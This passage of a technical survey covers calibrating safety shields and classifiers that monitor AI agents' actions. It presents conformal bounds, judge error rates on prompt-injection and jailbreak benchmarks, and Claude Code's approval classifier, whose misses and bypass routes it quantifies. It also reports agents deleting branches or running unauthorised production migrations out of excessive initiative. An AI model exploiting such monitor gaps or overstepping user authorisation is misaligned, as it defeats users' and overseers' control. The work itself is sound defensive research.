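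These compromises are sensible for identifying plants, where a user can look through a few candidates and missing a rare species does limited harm. They are a poor fit for a shield because the dangerous class is usually the rare one, and falling back on pooled data means that harmless actions mostly determine its threshold.

Even with a separate threshold for violations, errors can be concentrated in one kind of action. If 4% of deletions happen through shell scripts and the classifier misses all of those, a 5% bound on missed deletions can still hold. Ideally, the guarantee would apply to every individual action, but Paoletti (2025) explains in *Conformal prediction for reliable AI* that this is impossible for continuous inputs without assumptions about the distribution, unless the prediction sets are trivial. An engineer can instead choose groups in advance. For example, code can distinguish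 a shell command from a call to delete_file, so each could have its own threshold, but this requires collecting enough deletions of each kind.

### Setting a threshold for misses

A shield that only has to allow or block can use a simpler method. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended conformal prediction from wrong labels to any loss that has an upper limit *B* and never increases as the system becomes more cautious. Let λ be the level of caution and R̂(λ) the average loss on *n* calibration examples. Their method picks the least cautious λ for which

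(n/(n + 1)) · R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

and the expected loss on a new case is then at most α. The extra term, B/(n + 1), allows for the new case by charging it the worst possible loss. With 1,000 examples, B = 1 and α = 10%, the average calibration loss may be at most 9.91%, as Angelopoulos and Bates work out.

For missed violations, every calibration example is a violation and the loss is 1 if the shield allows it and 0 otherwise. The condition becomes

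(misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

If the classifier produces a risk score and the shield blocks everything at or above a threshold, the rule sets the threshold at the *j*-th lowest score among the n calibration violations, where *j* = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋. A new violation gets through only if it scores below the threshold, which puts its score among the lowest *j* of all n + 1. By exchangeability, this has probability *j*/(n + 1), which is at most α.

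Even with no misses, the left-hand side is 1/(n + 1). If that exceeds α, no threshold qualifies and the shield has to block everything. Meeting a 5% target therefore requires at least 19 violations in the sample, and meeting a 1% target requires at least 99. At these minimum sizes, the threshold is the lowest score of any violation in the sample, so a single low-scoring violation can make the shield block most harmless actions too.

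Because more caution must never increase the loss, the file agent needs separate thresholds, one that makes "delete" easier to trigger and one that makes "confirm" harder. If a single sensitivity setting made the labeller quicker to output both, turning it up would catch more deletions but also accept more false approvals, so the total harm could rise or fall. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for losses like this, the rule's expected loss can be arbitrarily close to the maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the proof into two steps, showing first that losses that never increase with caution make the method stable, and then that stability gives the guarantee. The second step can also cover other losses if somebody can show stability by different means.

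### Marginal and PAC guarantees

Both conformal methods give marginal guarantees. The probability is taken over both the calibration set and the new case, so α bounds an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. An operator, however, calibrates once and then uses the resulting threshold for months.

Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate the difference. They used their method to limit the share of polyp tissue that an image model misses, with a target of 10% and 1,000 calibration images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, below the target as the method guarantees, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, more than 40% of the splits exceeded 10%. Part of that variation comes from the finite test sets.

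If scores have no ties, the true miss rate of a shield whose threshold is set at the *j*-th lowest of *n* violation scores exactly follows a Beta(*j*, *n* + 1 − *j*) distribution. With 19 violations and a 5% target, *j* is 1, and the probability that the true miss rate exceeds *x* is (1 − *x*)¹⁹. The miss rate averages 5%, but the shield has a 38% chance of missing more than 5% of violations and a 14% chance of missing more than 10%.

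A PAC guarantee deals with this by treating the calibration set separately: with confidence 1 − δ over the calibration data, the miss rate is at most ε. This is the form that Baheri and Wei's template for probabilistic soundness requires, and Clopper-Pearson bounds have it too. To get it for a threshold, the engineer picks the largest *j* for which a binomial variable with *n* trials and probability ε is below *j* with probability at most δ. With 1,000 violations, ε = 5% and 95% confidence, that is about the 39th lowest score, whereas the marginal rule would use the 50th. With little data the difference is larger, as the minimum sample sizes show:

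| Target miss rate | Violations needed, marginal | Violations needed, 95% confidence | Random actions to label for the latter, if 0.5% are violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 5,800 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 11,800 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 59,800 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 599,000 |
| 0.02% | 4,999 | 14,978 | 3 million |

This confidence requires about three times as many examples. The extra examples are probably worth collecting for a shield that one operator will run for a long time, because the marginal figure is an average over calibrations that the operator will never carry out.

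A PAC guarantee can still concern the wrong quantity. Carlevaro, Narteni and colleagues (2024), in *A probabilistic scaling approach to conformal predictions in binary image classification*, start from a calibration set with at least (7.47/ε) · ln(1/δ) examples, safe and unsafe together. They compute a cut-off for which, with confidence 1 − δ,

P( unsafe and accepted ) ≤ ε

The guarantee bounds the probability that a random case is both unsafe and accepted, which can be small simply because unsafe cases are rare. For ε = 1% and 95% confidence, the formula requires 2,238 examples. If 0.5% of cases are unsafe, about 11 of these examples will be unsafe. With fewer than 12 unsafe examples, the method accepts every case. This is consistent with the guarantee because only 0.5% of cases are unsafe, but the threshold rule for misses does the opposite when violations are scarce. To hold the miss rate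 itself to 1%, an engineer would have to set ε to 0.005% and label about 448,000 actions.

### Ray's calibration experiment

Ray applied the marginal threshold rule to 23 language-model judges, using text from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks that hide instructions in the data an agent reads. The items were 97 user requests, counted as harmless, and 35 attack goals, counted as violations. Each judge rated the risk of every item from 0 to 100. Ray split the items into halves 500 times, each time setting the threshold on one half and measuring errors on the other, then swapping the halves.

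At a 5% target, every judge had to block everything because the sample was too small. Splitting 35 violations in two leaves 17 or 18 for calibration, which makes 1/(n + 1) 5.6% or 5.3%, above the target. Even a perfect judge would have had the same result. With 38 attack goals, each half would have had 19, just enough for the rule to permit something. Ray gives the same explanation and describes the effect as a reason to collect more violations.

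The results at 10% do depend on the judge. Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weights model from Google, missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of harmless items (uncertainty range 66% to 90%). At this target, the threshold is the lowest score among the 17 or 18 calibration violations. If all scores were distinct, the miss rate should average between 5% and 6%. It was probably lower because the judge gives whole-number ratings and several violations shared the lowest one, so the threshold caught them all. The judge blocked so many harmless requests because it rated most of them at least as risky as the lowest-rated attack goals.

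Gemma ranked items respectably compared with the other judges. Given a random violation and a random harmless item, it rated the violation higher about 81% of the time, counting ties as half. The 23 judges ranged from 66% to 86% on this measure. But meeting a strict miss target depends on the few violations with the lowest scores, and an average over all pairs contains little information about those.

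Testing 23 judges against four target miss rates gave 92 results. In 24, the judge blocked everything. In 26, the upper confidence limit on the miss rate was within the target, and in the other 42 only the measured rate was. Ray does not count a low measured rate as a certificate. That seems right with only 35 violations, because a judge that caught all of them would still have a Clopper-Pearson upper bound of 8.2% on its miss rate.

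With more labelled violations, a shield can meet a lower target, but they do not help the judge distinguish violations from harmless actions. Ray also ran eight judges on AgentHarm, a benchmark with 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless ones. At a 10% target, they blocked between 32% and 84% of the harmless tasks. On a hand-made set of 60 tool calls, where violations were easier to recognise, a 7-billion-parameter judge blocked 3% of harmless calls at the same target, and a 3-billion-parameter judge blocked 58%.

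The AgentDojo items were strings without the surrounding conversation or tool output, so a deployed judge with more context might do better. The experiment is more informative about calibration than about how good judges can be.

### When the labels themselves are wrong

All these methods treat the labels in the calibration set as true, but the labels usually come from people, who disagree about what counts as risky. Ray mentions concurrent work by Turan that found only moderate agreement between risk annotations.

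Some labelling mistakes make the shield too strict. If an annotator marks a harmless action as a violation, the classifier will probably give it a low risk score. With a small calibration set, that one score can become the threshold, and the shield then blocks nearly everything. In a Clopper-Pearson test, the same mistake counts as a miss and raises the number of examples needed for a 1% bound from 299 to 473.

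Overlooked violations are more dangerous. When an annotator marks a violation as harmless, it drops out of the set from which the engineer estimates β. This would matter little if annotators overlooked violations at random, but they may well overlook the same ones as the classifier, such as a clean-up script with a reassuring name. Let η be the share of violations that annotators overlook, and suppose the classifier misses all of them. If its miss rate on the recognised violations is *r*, then

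β = η + (1 − η) · r

With η = 2% and *r* = 1%, the true miss rate is almost 3%, although the calibration data support a bound of 1%. Collecting more data with the same annotators reduces the uncertainty about *r* but does not change η. The 15,000 examples needed for a 0.02% rate would therefore be wasted unless annotators overlook fewer than one violation in 5,000, and establishing that would take a second large study.

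Ray's main experiment labelled each string by its source, so every attack goal counted as a violation, even if its text looked like an ordinary request. Judges from seven vendors agreed with each other more than with these labels. Ray points out that the judges might share blind spots, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. If some attack goals do look harmless out of context, they probably set the threshold at the 10% target, and the 78% of blocked requests would partly reflect how the benchmark defines a violation.

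One remedy is to construct examples whose labels are certain. Ray built 123 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair have the same action and instruction, but the instruction comes from the user in one and from untrusted tool output in the other. The labels are exact under the rule that only the user can authorise an action. A 7-billion-parameter judge gave the unauthorised example the higher risk score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter judge did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the other 108.

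For some policies, an engineer can label an example by testing what the action does. They can run the file agent's proposed command on a copy of the disk and check whether any files disappear, which would expose the clean-up script whatever its name. Approvals are harder to check this way, because even the person who wrote "fine, but keep the tax folder" may not be sure whether it permits a particular deletion.

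## Measured error rates of classifiers that label agent actions

A shield needs a classifier only for rules that ordinary code cannot check. Hong and colleagues found that program logic could enforce 93 of 126 requirements: 42 of 51 for a customer-service agent, 17 of 18 for an in-car voice assistant, and 34 of 57 for a medical-records assistant. A language model wrote the medical rules, which account for 23 of the 33 rules that code could not enforce. In the two rule sets that people wrote, code could enforce 59 of 69 rules (86%). All but five of the 93 enforceable rules need no more than validating a tool call, fixing its format, or showing a standard confirmation or response.

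The 33 other rules concern tone and style, not making things up, following a set procedure, or common sense. Many of them govern what the agent says rather than what its tools do, so a shield that only filters tool calls may need learned labels for fewer of them. General-purpose agents are harder to shield. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks, and none of the 55 for general-purpose agents stated checkable rules that apply across all of an agent's tasks. An agent with a command line and an open-ended job often has no written rules that code could check.

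### Trading misses against false alarms

When a shield blocks every action whose risk score reaches a threshold, lowering that threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless actions. Each threshold therefore has its own miss rate and false-alarm rate, and the ROC curve shows this tradeoff across all thresholds. A miss rate is of little use without the matching false-alarm rate, because a shield that blocks every action has a miss rate of zero.

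Ray's second theorem describes the best curve that any classifier could achieve. Let I be the information available before the action runs, such as the text of a command. For a permitted miss rate β, define

roc_I(β) = min { P(block | harmless) : P(allow | violation) ≤ β }

where the minimum covers every rule that uses only I, including rules that make some decisions at random. The theorem says that this minimum is the lowest possible false-alarm rate, and that a likelihood-ratio test achieves it. Such a test blocks the observations that are most typical of violations relative to harmless actions. The result rests on a lemma that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933.

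Suppose that the file agent's classifier sees only one of three cues before any approval:

| Cue | Share of violations | Share of harmless steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command contains the word "delete" | 60% | 1% | 60 |
| The command runs a script | 30% | 9% | 3.3 |
| Anything else | 10% | 90% | 0.11 |

Blocking only steps that show the first cue misses 40% of violations and blocks 1% of harmless steps. Blocking scripts as well brings both rates to 10%. To cut the miss rate to 5%, the shield must also block a random half of all remaining steps, which raises the share of harmless steps blocked to 55%. No other rule based on the same three cues can lower one rate without raising the other. But if the classifier can read each script to check whether it deletes anything, the shield can allow the harmless scripts. It then blocks only 1% of harmless steps, instead of 10%, at the same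 10% miss rate.

A stronger model can move closer to the theorem's limit without any new information, because a real judge usually falls short of the best possible rule for the text it reads. An ensemble can help for the same reason. When Ray averaged the scores of three judges, the average ranked a random violation above a random harmless item 83.9% of the time, against 81.4% for the best single judge, although he did not test whether the difference was due to chance. Extra context can never make the best possible rule worse, but it may make a particular judge less accurate. The theorem assumes that blocking an action does not change what the agent proposes next.

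The ranking measure just used is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. A classifier can have a high AUC and still be unable to reach the error rates a shield needs. Ray checked his theory on an artificial judge whose scores follow a normal distribution centred on 0 for harmless actions and on 2.5 for violations, both with a standard deviation of 1. Its AUC is 96%. It blocks 11% of harmless actions at a 10% miss rate, 20% at a 5% miss rate, 43% at 1% and 72% at 0.1%. At the 0.02% miss rate that a 100-step task seemed to require, it would block 85%. Ray therefore recommends specifying a pair of error rates, such as at most 5% misses with at most 10% false alarms, instead of an AUC.

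### What language-model judges can tell apart

The 23 judges in Ray's calibration experiment had AUCs between 66% and 86% on the 132 AgentDojo strings, and larger models did not reliably do better. Qwen2.5 scored about 81% at both 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. After correcting for 22 comparisons, Ray found no judge significantly better than Gemma-2-9B. Only Llama-3.1-8B was significantly worse, and only under one of two standard corrections.

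This does not show that the judges are equally good, because with so few strings the study could typically detect only differences of about 10 percentage points or more. Detecting a 5-point difference would take between 269 and 1,977 strings, depending on the pair of judges.

The data mattered more than the size of the model. These are the AUCs of four judges on the AgentDojo strings and on three other sets:

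| Judge | 60 hand-made tool calls | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% | 81% | 90% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 99.8% | 81% | 91% | 93% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.7% | 81% | 92% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 66% | 58% | 58% |

InjecAgent is another benchmark of hidden instructions. Ray's sample from it had only 17 harmless items, so the figures from that sample are rough. Even so, an engineer who tested Llama-3.1-8B only on the hand-made calls would have badly overestimated the model.

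Llama Guard 3, a guardrail model that Meta trained to recognise harmful content, has the same problem. It missed 15% of violations among the hand-made calls and raised false alarms on 9% of harmless ones. On AgentDojo, it missed 46% of violations, and its false-alarm rate was 10%. A request to send money to a stranger's account may break an agent's policy without containing anything a content filter would flag.

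The four judges in the table date from 2024 and are small by current standards. The panel of 23 also included larger hosted models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, but Anthropic has released several stronger models since. Newer judges would probably do better when the text contains enough information to determine the correct label. But if an attack goal in AgentDojo reads exactly like a plausible user request, no model can reliably identify it from the text alone.

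Ray tested judges on 123 matched pairs in which the two versions differ only in who issued the instruction. A judge that saw only the action would have to give both versions the same score, so its concordance (the share of pairs it ranks correctly, counting ties as half) would be exactly 50%. When Ray included the source of the instruction, concordance was 96.7% for a 7-billion-parameter judge, 56.1% for a 3-billion-parameter judge, and 50% for a half-billion-parameter judge, which gave equal scores in every pair. Judges therefore needed the source to exceed 50% on these pairs, but only the largest of the three did much better with it.

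The 96.7% comes from comparing scores within pairs, so it is not an accuracy rate for a shield, which applies one threshold to all actions. A judge can rank every pair correctly and still rate some authorised actions as riskier than unauthorised actions in other pairs. The prompts also stated the source of each instruction. In a long transcript, where the agent has summarised a web page and then acted on its own summary, the judge would have to infer the source.

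### Labels for conversations and whole runs

Two recent monitors are similar to shields because they pair an automaton with labels drawn from free text. One of them, *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one in Toronto), checks for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a chatbot into giving harmful help. These attempts can stretch over several messages that each look innocent. SpecGuard labels each exchange with up to 15 facts, such as "the user states a harmful objective", "the user asks to continue" and "the reply contains procedural detail". Ten small automata then check for forbidden combinations of these facts, four within a single exchange and six across two consecutive ones. In runtime mode, SpecGuard holds back each reply until the automata have checked it.

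The team compared it with open-weights guard models that classify each exchange separately. These are the error rates for whole conversations, with two of the four guard models shown:

| Benchmark | Error | SpecGuard | GuardReasoner-8B | ShieldGemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | Misses | 1.6% | 37.3% | 91.3% |
| | False alarms | 2.8% | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| SafeDialBench, English | Misses | 3.1% | 52.5% | 90.5% |
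| | False alarms | 10.7% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SafeMTData | Misses | 9.3% | 41.7% | 86.5% |
| | False alarms | 3.6% | 6.5% | 1.7% |

Some of these gaps come from the classifiers' thresholds. ShieldGemma missed nine in ten harmful English conversations, but its AUC was 90%, not far below SpecGuard's 94%. It ranked the conversations fairly well, and with a lower threshold it would have caught many more of the harmful ones. The Chinese comparison with GuardReasoner is more informative, because the two systems had nearly the same false-alarm rate and SpecGuard missed far fewer harmful conversations.

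Tracking the order of events also helped. With the labels unchanged, adding the six rules that span two exchanges caught 172 more harmful English conversations and produced 14 more false alarms.

SpecGuard's labels come from 52 hand-written text matchers instead of a learned classifier. The matchers recognise things like numbered steps, quantities and phrases of refusal. The same conversation therefore always gets the same labels, but they can still be wrong. The checks that Xiao and colleagues use are less likely to be wrong, because they mostly read structured fields instead of free text. Hand-written patterns may also be easy to evade once an attacker has read them, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the rules could help people evade them.

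The team reports errors only for whole conversations, which is the larger gap for a shield. A verdict can be right even when several of the labels behind it are wrong, so the table does not give an error rate for individual labels. TRAC's labelling accuracies of 77% to 99% are closer to what a shield needs, but they do not separate misses from false alarms.

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to sort each step of an agent's run into one of 16 or 32 event types. The types are learned during training so that the sequence of events helps predict whether the task will fail. Training needs only the final outcome of each run, so nobody has to label individual steps. A recurrent network uses the events to issue warnings. A separate algorithm condenses the same events into an automaton, which averaged between 5 and 32 states depending on the setting and kept about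 91% of the network's score for ranking risk.

The network was tested on four agent benchmarks. Its warning threshold was set by conformal calibration on successful runs, so that about 10% of such runs would raise a false alarm. Averaged across warning horizons, the network caught between 56% and 93% of failing runs, depending on the benchmark. The calibration guarantee limits false alarms but not misses, whereas a shield would need a guarantee that limits misses.

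PrefixGuard's events are hard to use in a shield for two further reasons. The event types have no fixed meaning, and different actions can share one, so "delete" and "rename" might get the same label. Task failure is also a poor stand-in for a policy violation. Huang and colleagues checked 359 runs of a retail agent against five explicit rules and confirmed violations in 21 of the 265 successful runs and 19 of the 94 failed ones. A perfect predictor of failure would have missed the 21 successful runs with violations and raised an alarm on 75 failed runs in which the team found none.

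Sorting steps into a few types also discards information. A version of the network that read the full step records scored 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points higher on average, depending on the benchmark. This fits Ray's theorem, since no rule based on the event types can beat the best rule based on the records they summarise. Shield designers accept a similar loss to get a finite model that the shield can analyse.

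### Claude Code's approval classifier

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on developers' own machines and originally asked the user before running most of them. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approved 93% of these requests and over time stopped paying close attention. Similarly, a user who approves the file agent's request may not have read it.

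In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. It is meant to stop actions that the user did not intend, including ones that the agent takes out of excessive initiative. Anthropic's examples from its own incident log include deleting remote code branches after misreading an instruction and trying to run migrations on a production database. The classifier has two stages, and it blocks an action only if both stages flag it. gu-log (2026), a technical blog, reported the error rates from Anthropic's evaluation in March:

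| Error rate | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms and roughly triples the misses. In a session with 1,000 harmless calls, the first stage alone would interrupt about 85 times and the two together about four times. A company could reasonably choose the two-stage version for a product that people use all day, especially if they would otherwise turn the checks off. But a shield built on the two-stage labels would let through about one in six of the overeager actions.

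Even the 17% miss rate is uncertain, because it comes from only about nine misses in 52 actions. If the examples are independent, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the miss rate is 28% at 95% confidence. The synthetic set is larger, so it gives a tighter bound, but only for the kinds of leak its designers thought of.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced the change for individual and team subscribers in August. Hyrax reported a test in which auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), while human testers blocked 143 (13.6%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* also describes the classifier as catching more dangerous actions than developers who approved commands by hand.

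This is good evidence for replacing routine clicking with a classifier, but an 11% miss rate is still high for a safety bound. That rate also should not be paired with the 0.4% false-alarm rate from March, because the classifier may have changed in between. The two rates describe one point on a trade-off curve only if they come from the same version at the same threshold.

An independent stress test gave a much worse result. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the researchers wrote 128 scenarios about routine maintenance, such as cleaning up branches and restarting services, and varied how clearly the user had specified the target. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 authorised ones (20%). According to BestHub, this does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the scenarios deliberately placed permitted and forbidden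 targets side by side. Claude Opus labelled the actions and people checked its labels, but some may still be wrong, particularly in borderline cases like these.

An engineer therefore cannot treat a miss rate from one of these tests as a fixed property of the classifier. If the file agent mostly receives instructions like "clean up the old branches", the 81% may be more relevant than the 17%, even though it comes from artificial scenarios.

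The stress test also shows that a classifier's miss rate can be lower than the whole system's. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that some actions skip the classifier by design. In the stress test, only 160 of the 253 actions reached the classifier, and it missed 70% of the unauthorised ones among those. Together with the overall counts, this implies that the classifier let through 64 unauthorised actions and another 51 went through without reaching it. The classifier's miss rate leaves out those 51, and a more accurate classifier would not have stopped them.

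## Shields that act on a set of possible labels

The shields described so far take one label for each step and treat it as certain. A shield can instead take a prediction set from a conformal classifier and permit an action only if it would permit that action under every label in the set. For example, the prediction set for one of the file agent's messages contained both "confirm" and "other", with "confirm" slightly more likely. A shield that uses only the most likely label unlocks deletion after this message, but one that uses the whole set keeps deletion locked because the user may not have approved anything.

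This restores the over-approximating model that the soundness proof needs, one that allows everything the real system might do and perhaps more. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) prove a result of this kind for agents that cannot observe their state directly. If the model includes every transition the real system can make, a shield that keeps the model out of bad states also keeps the real system out of them, even if the model's probabilities are wrong.

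If a shield acts on a single label and that label is wrong, the over-approximation fails because it leaves out the real situation. If the shield acts on a set of labels that contains the true one, it covers the real situation. Conformal calibration guarantees that the set contains the true label with a stated probability, but not with certainty.

### Combining a shield with a conformal classifier

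*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) presents such a shield for a robot that works out its position from camera images. The labels are therefore states of the world, not actions.

They start with a shield for a robot that always knows its true state. For each state *s* and action *a*, they compute σ(*s*, *a*), the probability that the robot reaches an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps after taking *a*, if it acts as safely as possible from then on. The shield permits every action whose risk is within a limit λ:

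Δ(s) = { a : σ(s, a) ≤ λ }

This requires a model of how the robot moves, but not of how a position on the ground turns into a camera image, which would be much harder to write.

A conformal classifier then turns each image into a set *C* of possible states, which contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α. The combined shield permits only the actions that the original shield permits in all of those states:

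Δ̂(C) = ⋂ Δ(s), over all s in C

If *C* contains the true state, every action in Δ̂(C) is also in Δ for the true state, so its risk is at most λ. The combined shield can therefore permit an action with risk above λ only when *C* omits the true state.

Fifteen states form 32,767 non-empty sets, and the number roughly doubles with each extra state. Scarbro and colleagues point out that a shield can avoid storing an answer for each set by computing the intersection only for the sets that come up while the robot is running.

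### What coverage does not prove

Scarbro and colleagues write in their abstract that the rule results in local safety, but in the body of the paper they present this as a goal. Local safety would mean that, at any point in a shielded run, the permitted action has a risk of at most λ with probability at least 1 − α. Even this guarantee would be optimistic, because σ assumes that, from the next step onwards, the robot perceives its state perfectly and chooses the safest actions.

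The argument about *C* would prove the local guarantee if the calibration images came from the situations the shielded robot meets when it behaves as dangerously as the shield permits. In practice, the first calibration images come from an unshielded robot that acts at random. The shielded robot may spend more time in places where the classifier does badly. Scarbro and colleagues leave to future work both the local proof and a procedure for collecting images that better match those situations.

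They prove a global guarantee, which limits the probability that a whole run becomes unsafe, only for a robot that perceives its state perfectly. They leave the case of imperfect perception open. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* presents several other shields that guarantee a limit on the risk of a whole run, but these also assume that the agent knows its state and that the designer knows the full model.

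Even with better calibration data, the coverage figure would still be an average over all images, including those for which the shield permits no action. Suppose that coverage is 95% and that, for half of the images, the shield finds an action that is safe in every state in the set. The sets for the other images tend to be large and seldom omit the true state, so nearly all the omissions could occur when the robot is allowed to move. The set would then omit the true state in about 10% of those cases.

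The average also covers all 15 states, so the omissions could be concentrated in one state, such as one at the edge of the taxiway, just as they could be in a rare class.

### The taxiing experiment

Scarbro and colleagues tested their shield in a simulation of a system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway, using a small wheeled robot as the aircraft. They collected 5,500 images with the robot at random positions, and used 60% for training, 10% for validation and 15% each for calibration and testing. The 15 states combine five positions across the taxiway with three headings. At each step the robot goes straight, left or right, and 10% of the time it takes a different action from the one the controller chose. A run fails if the robot leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

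They tried coverage levels of 95%, 99% and 99.5%, and three shield thresholds, which required an action to leave the robot at least a 70%, 80% or 90% chance of staying safe over the next five steps. They then calculated what would happen in runs of up to 30 steps if the robot always took the worst permitted action, the safest one, or a random one. For this calculation, they replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often each true state produced each prediction set.

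Higher coverage made failure less likely, but it also made the robot more likely to get stuck, with the shield permitting no action. In the published model of the robot's movements, a set of just two possible states can cause this when the robot is at the far left of the taxiway. If it faces left, it has to turn right, because going straight takes it off the taxiway and turning left counts as turning too far. If it faces right, it can't turn right again, because that also counts as turning too far, so no action is acceptable in both states.

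The shield threshold had a similar effect. A stricter threshold allows fewer actions in each state, so the sets of allowed actions have less in common. At 95% coverage, however, stricter thresholds reduced failures and caused only slightly more stuck states.

For comparison, Scarbro and colleagues gave the original shield the network's single best prediction. This version could never get stuck, because the shield permitted at least one action in every state. The conformal version generally failed less often. With 95% coverage it could also complete more runs, but with higher coverage it completed fewer because it often got stuck. Part of its lower failure rate comes from runs that got stuck before they could fail.

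The calibration set of 825 images was small for such high coverage. The threshold for 99.5% coverage is the 822nd-lowest score, so a handful of difficult images determine how large all the sets are. Separate thresholds for each state would prevent the errors from concentrating in one state. However, there are only about 55 images per state, which is enough for 95% coverage but not for 99% or 99.5%. At those levels every set would contain every state, and the robot would never move.

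### A later comparison

Scarbro and Mangal tested the conformal shield again in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, using the classifier outputs from the earlier study. They compared it with shields that also use the history of the run and the probability of each state. The simplest of these keeps a single belief, which is a probability for each state, and updates it after each image. It permits an action only if the probability that the action is acceptable is at least a chosen threshold β.

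Another version, the belief envelope, allows for uncertainty about the classifier's error rates. It puts a Clopper-Pearson interval around each rate, keeps a region that contains every belief consistent with those intervals, and uses the worst belief in the region. In Scarbro and Mangal's worked example, the probability of state 1 starts between 40% and 60%. The classifier then gives an output that occurs 70% to 90% of the time in state 1 and 20% to 40% of the time in state 2, which moves the probability of state 1 to between 54% and 87%. If an action is acceptable only in state 1 and β is 60%, the shield blocks it because the lower bound of 54% is below β.

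These are the results for 20-step runs with a trained controller:

| Shield | Setting | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 99.5% coverage | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal | 95% coverage | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Belief envelope | β = 90% | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Single belief | β = 95% | 47% | 15% | 38% |

No setting is good enough for a real aircraft. The conformal shield had the lowest failure rate of the four, but at the setting that achieved it, the shield stopped nearly every run. Scarbro and Mangal attribute this to the information the shield ignores. A robot that was on the centre line one step ago cannot now be at the edge, but a classifier that processes each image separately may still include the edge in the set. The shield also gives every state in the set the same weight, however unlikely. The test did not measure whether coverage still holds once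 the shield changes where the robot goes.

### Tracking the possible states of the file agent

Prediction sets can also work for the file agent. Instead of a single tracked state, its shield can keep a set *Q* of states that the policy automaton might be in, starting with "waiting" alone. Write δ(*q*, ℓ) for the state to which label ℓ takes the automaton from state *q*. When the classifier returns the set *C* for a proposed step, the shield permits the step only if δ(*q*, ℓ) is not "bad" for any *q* in *Q* and any ℓ in *C*. If the step runs, the new set is

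Q_new = { δ(q, ℓ) : q in Q, ℓ in C }

Here is a five-step run that includes the misread message from the earlier example:

| Step | Event | Prediction set | Decision | Possible states afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent lists the files in a folder | other | Permit | waiting |
| 2 | The user answers an old question: "yes, that looks right" | confirm, other | Permit | waiting, cleared |
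| 3 | The agent tries to delete the old invoices | delete | Block | waiting, cleared |
| 4 | A dialog box asks about the invoices, and the user clicks "approve" | confirm | Permit | cleared |
| 5 | The agent deletes the invoices | delete | Permit | cleared |

A shield that took "confirm" as the label at step 2 would have allowed the deletion at step 3. This shield blocks it because "waiting" is still a possible state. A click in the dialog box resolves the uncertainty, because code can label the click exactly and "confirm" leads to "cleared" from either state.

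As long as every prediction set contains the true label, *Q* contains the true state. *Q* contains the true state at the start, and each update follows every combination of a possible state and a possible label, including the true combination. The shield blocks any step that could lead to "bad" from a state in *Q*, so no violation can occur.

This method also handles repeated messages better than the independent updating that Li and colleagues studied. If an automatic reply produces the set {confirm, other}, "waiting" stays in *Q* whether the reply arrives once or nine times.

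A single set that omits the true label can remove this protection. If the classifier had returned only "confirm" at step 2, *Q* would have shrunk to "cleared" although the true state was still "waiting". Later updates start from the states in *Q*, so even a later set containing all three labels could not bring "waiting" back. The shield would then permit every later deletion, as it does after a single false "confirm".

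Omitting a true "confirm" does less harm, because the agent only has to ask again. The engineer should therefore set coverage separately for each label. High coverage of "other" limits false approvals and high coverage of "delete" limits missed deletions, while coverage of "confirm" only affects how useful the agent is. The earlier test set can support 99.8% coverage for "other" but only about 95% for "delete".

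Large sets can make the shield block harmless steps. While "waiting" is in *Q*, the shield blocks any step whose set contains "delete". If the classifier is poor or the required coverage is very high, every step's set may contain "delete", and then the agent can't even list the files in a folder. Ordinary code can make the sets smaller by removing impossible labels. For example, a user's message is never a deletion, and neither is a call to a tool that only lists files. As long as the code is right, removing these labels doesn't lower the sets' coverage.

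Keeping a set of possible states is a standard technique in runtime verification, the study of monitors that check a system while it runs. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) explain that a monitor often observes only part of a system's behavior, so its verdict may be inconclusive. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks all the states its automata could have reached and reports a violation only if no continuation from any of them could satisfy the rule. A shield has to treat inconclusive cases differently, because once a violation is certain, it is too late to block it.

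### Passing sets through a program

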